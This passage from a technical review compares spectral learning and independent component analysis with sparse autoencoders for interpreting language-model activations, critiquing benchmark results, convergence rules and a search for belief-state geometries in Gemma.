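Their simplest example alternates between the symbols 1 and 2 forever, starting with 2 with a small probability $\epsilon$ and with 1 otherwise. The pair matrix has singular values $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. However small $\epsilon$ is, dropping the second singular value leaves a one-dimensional model that gives every sequence a probability of zero. The remaining dimension only measures whether a 2 comes next, so it can't represent the 1 that follows each 2.

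No one-dimensional model could do well here, but in a second example the algorithm misses a good small model. The second example adds a third state that starts with probability $\delta$ and repeats the symbol 3 forever. If $\delta$ is tiny, a two-dimensional model that ignores this state is nearly perfect. The singular values are $1-\epsilon-\delta$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. If $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the algorithm keeps the third state and discards the dimension it needs for the alternation.

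Both examples depend on a starting distribution that differs from the long-run one. Averaging over a long sequence fixes them. It does not fix a second cause, which is that hidden states with different futures can emit nearly the same symbols. If neither problem is present, Kulesza and colleagues can bound the total error for $t$ symbols by

$$\sqrt m\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\sigma_{\min}(O)}\right)^{t+3}\sigma_{k+1},$$

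where $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value that the model drops. Even with four perfectly visible states and ten symbols, $\sigma_{k+1}$ has to be below 0.00006 for the bound to fall below 1. The power-law singular values of real language models offer no such cut-off.

### Choosing a loss and a table

*Low-Rank Spectral Learning with Weighted Loss Functions* (Kulesza, Jiang and Singh, 2015) offered a remedy a year later. It starts from the observation that a small model can't predict everything well. For example, suppose a system emits ten a's and then b's forever. One one-dimensional model predicts the first ten symbols perfectly and gives the rest a probability of zero. Another treats a and b as equally likely throughout, which is worse at first but better for longer sequences. Which model is preferable depends on what the user needs.

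The user therefore gives each sequence $x$ a weight $w(x)$, and the loss is the sum of $w(x)^2$ times the squared error in the probability of $x$. The algorithm multiplies each entry of the Hankel matrix by the weight of its sequence, learns a rank-$k$ model from the result, and divides the weights out again when predicting. If the table includes all pasts and futures, and the weights fall fast enough with length, the loss is at most

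$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2 .$$

Small discarded singular values now do guarantee a small loss. For interpretability, the weights could also protect a rare but dangerous continuation.

An infinite table is impossible unless the weights are zero for all but finitely many sequences, so the practical advice is to use the largest feasible table. The loss fell steadily as the table grew, both in experiments on HMMs with 100 states and in predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time. On the Wikipedia text, tables with all strings of up to two characters (7,482 rows) did better than tables with single characters (86 rows) at every rank. The paper also shows that larger tables can hurt in contrived cases.

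If the table must be small, its rows and columns need to be chosen carefully. In *Spectral Learning of Predictive State Representations with Insufficient Statistics*, Kulesza, Jiang and Singh (2015) drew 10,000 random sets of four pasts and four futures for one HMM with 100 states. The errors varied widely, and the usual choice of the shortest sequences did worse than the average random set. Their search method reduced the error by about a factor of ten. It looks for sets whose learned update matrices have small singular values, because with a complete table none would exceed 1.

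They expect almost any real system to have a rank far beyond what a computer can handle. One reason is that outside influences and sensor noise add to the rank, because a learner can't distinguish them from the system itself. Irrelevant details that persist in a network's activations add to it for the same reason.

### Expectation maximisation and negative probabilities

Expectation maximisation (EM) has no comparable guarantee, but it can work better. Zhao and Poupart (2014), in *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning*, compared the two methods on synthetic data. Spectral learning was more accurate with 4 hidden states and 8 symbols, given the correct rank and enough data, but EM did better with 50 hidden states and 100 symbols. They suspect that spectral learning had too little data for the larger model.

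The spectral models also often gave sequences negative probabilities. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues allows this because it limits only the absolute error. The larger test has $100^{50}$ possible sequences of 50 symbols, with an average probability of $10^{-100}$, so an estimate can be negative and still have a very small absolute error. More data and a better choice of rank made negative values less common.

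Hsu and colleagues point out that clipping negative estimates to zero can only reduce the total error. But the estimates must also sum to one, and Zhao and Poupart note that existing error bounds don't cover the adjustments that make them do so. They conjecture that requiring the learned matrices to be non-negative from the start would make the problem NP-hard.

Zhao and Poupart offer two explanations for EM's success. EM maximises the likelihood of the data directly, and it uses whole sequences, whereas spectral learning uses only single observations, pairs and triples. Abraham and colleagues show that triples are enough for the best possible rate with two hidden states, which limits the second explanation. They also argue that EM's known failures with similar emission distributions mostly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

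Local optima were less of a problem than expected from the theory. Different random starts gave somewhat different but generally good results. In a test with two states and two symbols, EM consistently found parameters that fitted the data better than the true ones, which is a sign of overfitting rather than of getting stuck. We can infer little about models with thousands of states from such a small one. The simulations of Shaw and colleagues also showed that better predictions don't mean EM has found the right hidden states.

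### Refining a spectral estimate

The methods can be combined by using a spectral estimate as the starting point for EM, which then uses the full sequences to improve the estimate and keeps every probability non-negative. The talk *Partial Information from Spectral Methods* (2014) takes a related approach. Because spectral estimates tend to be inaccurate on small datasets, it uses them only for partial information about the parameters.

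Prior knowledge of the state can also make up for missing data. In *Completing State Representations using Spectral Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2018), the user supplies an imperfect description of the state, and the spectral method learns what is missing. The algorithm uses the angles between subspaces to pick out the relevant parts of the description, so it can tolerate errors in the description. Even weak prior knowledge could significantly improve the results on synthetic HMMs, an aircraft identification task and gene sequences.

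For a language model, SAE features could provide such a description. The spectral method would then only have to find the predictive information the SAE missed, which should take less data than learning the whole state.

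## How spectral directions compare with sparse autoencoders on pretrained models

A spectral method could find useful directions in real language models even without a guarantee that covers them. Independent component analysis (ICA) has been tested most directly. Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* (June 2026) applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer, and compared the results with public SAEs.

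### Getting ICA to converge

FastICA converges when none of its directions changes by more than a small threshold in one iteration. With raw activations, it converged within the iteration limit on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers.

Liu and Han first divided every activation by its length. This stops a few very long activations from dominating the averages, but it discards any information in the length. They also loosened the stopping rule. If a layer failed the strict version, they accepted it once 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the others as unstable. Together, these two changes raised the number of accepted GPT-2 layers from 2 to 10:

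| Rule for accepting a layer | Raw activations | Activations scaled to length one |
|---|---:|---:|
| All components settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% settled | 6 | 10 |

For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

The halving seems to have mattered a lot for Gemma. Its activations have 2,304 dimensions, but the highest component number in a random sample of 47 from its transformer layers is 890. That would be almost impossible if those layers had kept all 2,304 components, so most of the layers probably kept 1,152 or fewer.

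A later ICA Lens release for Gemma lists 2,304 components and exactly 50 rounds for every layer, but gives no convergence status. The release for GPT-2 lists 20 rounds per layer, compared with an average of about 230 in the paper. The identical counts suggest that these fits stopped at a fixed limit, whether or not the components had converged.

### Reading the components

To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged ones at random from each model. An annotator looked at examples where each component scored highly, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced it. (The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a large negative score also counts as a strong response.)

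Of the 150 components, 142 received a label and 127 received one with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for those 127 and judged that the evidence supported 121 of the labels fully and 6 partly.

Random sampling makes this much better evidence than hand-picked examples. But the second expert knew the proposed labels, and neither SAE features nor random directions went through the same process. The missing random baseline matters because random features can match trained SAEs on automatic tests of interpretability, according to a study cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

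Many of the labels were also simple. The annotators tied 54 components mainly to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to surface forms such as an initial letter. Other components followed a topic or depended on a repetition much earlier in the text. Components that needed more context tended to have lower excess kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Directions are harder to determine when the data along them are closer to Gaussian, so ICA may be least precise for the components that depend on a longer history.

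### Benchmark results

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on two tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs. The first test, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can identify a class of texts, such as articles about world news. It averages each feature over an article's tokens, picks the $k$ features whose averages best separate world news from other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. ICA scores can be negative, so Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half.

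ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than principal component analysis and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training. A full set of principal components spans the same space as a full set of independent components, so ICA's advantage over principal component analysis probably comes from its choice of axes. This is the paper's best evidence that higher moments are useful.

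On layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also did better than two small Matryoshka SAEs, so having a small dictionary doesn't explain ICA's result. (In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary also works as a smaller SAE.)

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few features affects one class without affecting others. It sets the $N$ features most associated with a class to zero, rebuilds the activation, and measures how much the classifiers for that class and for other classes change.

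ICA did better than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate. As $N$ grew, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. The ICA Lens project's website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, attributes this to ICA having fewer components, so that removing 500 features takes out a much larger share of them and causes more side effects. Even if a Gemma layer keeps all 2,304 components, 500 is about 11% of the resulting 4,608 halves, compared with 3% of the features in an SAE with 16,384.

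Chanin's audit of SAEBench gives good reasons to discount ICA's lead on this second test. When Chanin ran the test repeatedly on the same Gemma SAE with $N = 50$, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With $N$ at 50 or more, scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes them worse. On synthetic data with known features, scores at $N = 10$ had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends not using the test. Liu and Han cite the audit and treat the test as only one piece of evidence.

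Sparse probing was more reliable, but good scores on it don't require accurate directions. On Chanin's synthetic data, a classifier that could use 16 SAE features detected individual true features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE. Yet the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA could therefore match SAEs on sparse probing even if both methods got many directions wrong.

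### Partial overlap with SAE features

SAE decoder directions are more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't reward this, so the two methods probably respond to some of the same structure. To compare individual directions, Liu and Han found the closest SAE decoder direction for each ICA component. For the 50 audited components from each model, the absolute cosine similarities were:

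| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The best match among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09. A typical ICA component therefore has a related SAE feature, but not a close match. Most components would be well below the 0.7 similarity that Paulo and Belrose required when comparing two SAEs.

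These figures may understate the agreement, depending on which ICA directions were compared. Each component has one direction for reading its value from an activation and another for writing it back, and the two can differ greatly. For example, if one coordinate has 100 times the variance of another and a component weights them equally after whitening, its reading and writing directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. SAE decoder directions are for writing, so the fair comparison is with ICA's writing directions.

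In the same passage about a bank, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short span, while some ICA components changed more gradually and stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

Comparing an SAE feature with its closest ICA component can expose a poor label. The public label for one Gemma SAE feature was "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the closest ICA component responded to narratives about women. The SAE feature's value was 99.5 on a test sentence about a woman's interests and 77.0 when the same sentence was about a man, so the public label seems incomplete.

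### Would a second fit find the same components?

Liu and Han's results are good evidence that ICA is useful, but they don't establish identifiability. The paper doesn't report whether components recur with different random starts or different samples of text. Its convergence rule compares successive rounds of a single run, which is a much weaker test.

Convergence is weak evidence that a fit is correct. After scaling, nine of GPT-2's layers met the strict convergence rule with only 1,000 activations, which are too few to determine 768 directions accurately. Eight layers met it with a million activations.

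A better test is to run ICA from many random starts and on many resampled versions of the data, then measure how consistently each component returns, as described in *Icasso algorithm*, part of the documentation for the stabilized-ica software package. Components that don't return may reflect numerical problems, too little data or a poor fit of the ICA model. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka examined whether the ICA axes of word embeddings are reproducible within a language and across languages.

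The closest evidence for language-model activations is the experiment on two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, in which ICA reduced the alignment error only slightly. That is a harder test because the two models may have learned different variables. Fitting ICA twice to the same model would separate differences caused by the method from differences between models.

The choice of text could matter too. Liu has since released fits to two corpora, but one is for Qwen 3.5 2B and the other for its Base version, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the text. ICA Lens' *Future projects* suggests that different corpora may expose different directions, and proposes combining several fits to get more components than one fit allows. This could be useful, but if different corpora do expose different directions, the components depend on the text as well as the model.

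The looser stopping rule lets FastICA stop while up to 38 of GPT-2's 768 components are still changing. Because FastICA keeps its directions perpendicular after whitening, the settled components determine the subspace that contains the others, but not the axes within it. Several nearly Gaussian variables would produce this pattern. The subspace could then be reproducible even if its individual directions were not, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for some SAE features. Liu and Han are right to flag these components, because their directions can't be treated as identified.

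Liu and Han measured how non-Gaussian the components are, but not whether they are independent. Components that are uncorrelated by construction can still tend to be large at the same time. Correlating their squared scores would be a simple way to check for this. Some dependence seems likely, because on one occurrence of "bank", for example, components labelled "Business", "Organization" and "Pay" were all among the five strongest.

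Scaling activations to length one makes exact independence even less plausible. If all the sources but one are fixed, the squared length of the activation is a quadratic function of the remaining source, so at most two values of that source can make it equal one. If the sources were independent and ICA kept every dimension, each source could therefore take at most two values, but a topic present to varying degrees would take more. The scaling helps FastICA converge, but it also rules out the exact conditions of FastICA's theorem for most realistic features. The resulting dependence between any two components may still be small.

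### What the comparison costs

ICA needs far less computation than training an SAE. By a rough estimate for one Gemma layer, training an SAE with 16,384 features on 500 million activations takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as 230 rounds of FastICA, or 200 times as much as 50 rounds. ICA also needs 500 times fewer activations from the language model.

Memory is a bigger problem because the ICA pipeline, unlike SAE training, loads all the activations at once. This takes about 9 gigabytes for a Gemma layer at four bytes per number, and according to ICA Lens, it becomes a limitation for models with around 27 billion parameters.

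ICA's compute savings matter most for a new model or an unusual set of texts. For Gemma 2 2B, researchers can download public SAEs, which also offer many more features. The missing stability test would be easy to run, since fitting ICA ten times per layer would still take less arithmetic than training one large SAE.

### Searching Gemma for belief states

A belief about three hidden states needs at least a plane, but an ICA component is only one direction. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in April 2026, introduces a hybrid method that builds such shapes from SAE features. Levinson tested the method on the five-process toy transformer, then applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

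As in the toy experiment, the method groups SAE decoder directions by subspace. It sorts the 16,384 features of a public SAE into 512 groups and, separately, into 768. For each group, it adds the contributions of the active features at every token and fits a simplex to the results. The coordinates of a point in the simplex are non-negative and sum to one, so they could represent probabilities of hidden states. Levinson selected 13 groups that seemed to have at least three corners. Eleven had three, two had four, and each group contained 4 to 26 SAE features.

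A simplex can also appear when the model represents no belief. Several features might each respond to a different context and together cover a triangle without representing a mixture of its corners, which Levinson calls a tiling artefact. To rule it out, he tested whether all the simplex coordinates together predicted Gemma's next-token log-probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. He ran the test on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, separately near the corners and in the interior.

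Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version:

| Group | SAE features | Suggested meaning of the corners | Passed near corners | Passed in interior | Steering score |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content words, function words, specialised terms | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | Simple, formal and complex syntax | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | Simple, formal and instructional text | No | Yes | Not tested |
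| 512_504 | 22 | Function words, nouns, predicates | No | Yes | Not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | Third, first and second person | Yes | No | 0.419 |

The gains were moderate. For group 512_181, the average $R^2$ rose from 0.539 to 0.612 near the corners and from 0.160 to 0.235 in the interior. The reported p-values are tiny, but their calculation assumes that the 50 tokens are independent evidence, even though the tokens' probabilities come from the same positions in the text.

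The test also favours the simplex, because a triangle has two free coordinates and the test compares them with a single number. Two unrelated features could predict better together than either does alone, without representing a belief. A fairer baseline would use the best two features in the group, or the best three if the simplex has four corners. Levinson acknowledges that group 512_181 may combine several distinctions instead of representing one mixture.

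As a control, Levinson also divided the SAE features into random groups. Three of these looked enough like a simplex to go through the same tests, and none passed, while five of the 13 real groups did. He presents this difference as the central result, but three controls are too few to establish much. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real groups about 29% of the time.

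Levinson also tried to steer the model by pushing activations from one corner towards another, and used a second language model to check whether the new text matched the description of the target corner. Group 768_596 had the highest steering score, 0.419, but one of the random groups reached 0.358. Of the five groups that passed the prediction test, only 768_596 had a steering score, because the other four groups' corner descriptions weren't reliable enough for them to be included in the steering test.

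Other results also make group 768_596 look more like tiling than a belief about grammatical person. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, its coordinates had an average $R^2$ of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single feature. Near each corner, a single SAE feature accounted for at least 97% of the group's activity. The automatic descriptions of these three features mention programming terms, non-profit organisations and conversational phrases.

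Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes from one layer of one model. He argues that confirming a belief state will require texts for which researchers can check the hidden variable. Researchers could also test whether the coordinates change from token to token as a belief should. Levinson's method does not use those transitions, which predictive-state methods are designed to estimate.

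### Other comparisons on pretrained models

Direct comparisons between spectral methods and SAEs on pretrained models seem very rare. Besides *ICA Lens*, the main one from 2026 is by Dhor and Chen, who tested how well small sets of functions or SAE features predict their own values at the next layer. Which type predicted better depended on how they selected the SAE features.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* covers more models but doesn't include SAEs. In seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 93% to 100% of subjects had subspaces that matched across two halves of the prompts. *ICA Lens* lacks this test of reproducibility, although the test applies to subspaces of 50 modes and not to single directions. The match may not be due to the dynamics. In a test on five subjects, the fitted map's prediction error was only about 22% lower than the error from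 assuming that the activation stays the same, so much of the map's accuracy comes from the similarity of neighbouring layers.

No published study seems to have used spectral methods to learn predictive states from a pretrained model's activations and then compared those states with SAE features on the same text.
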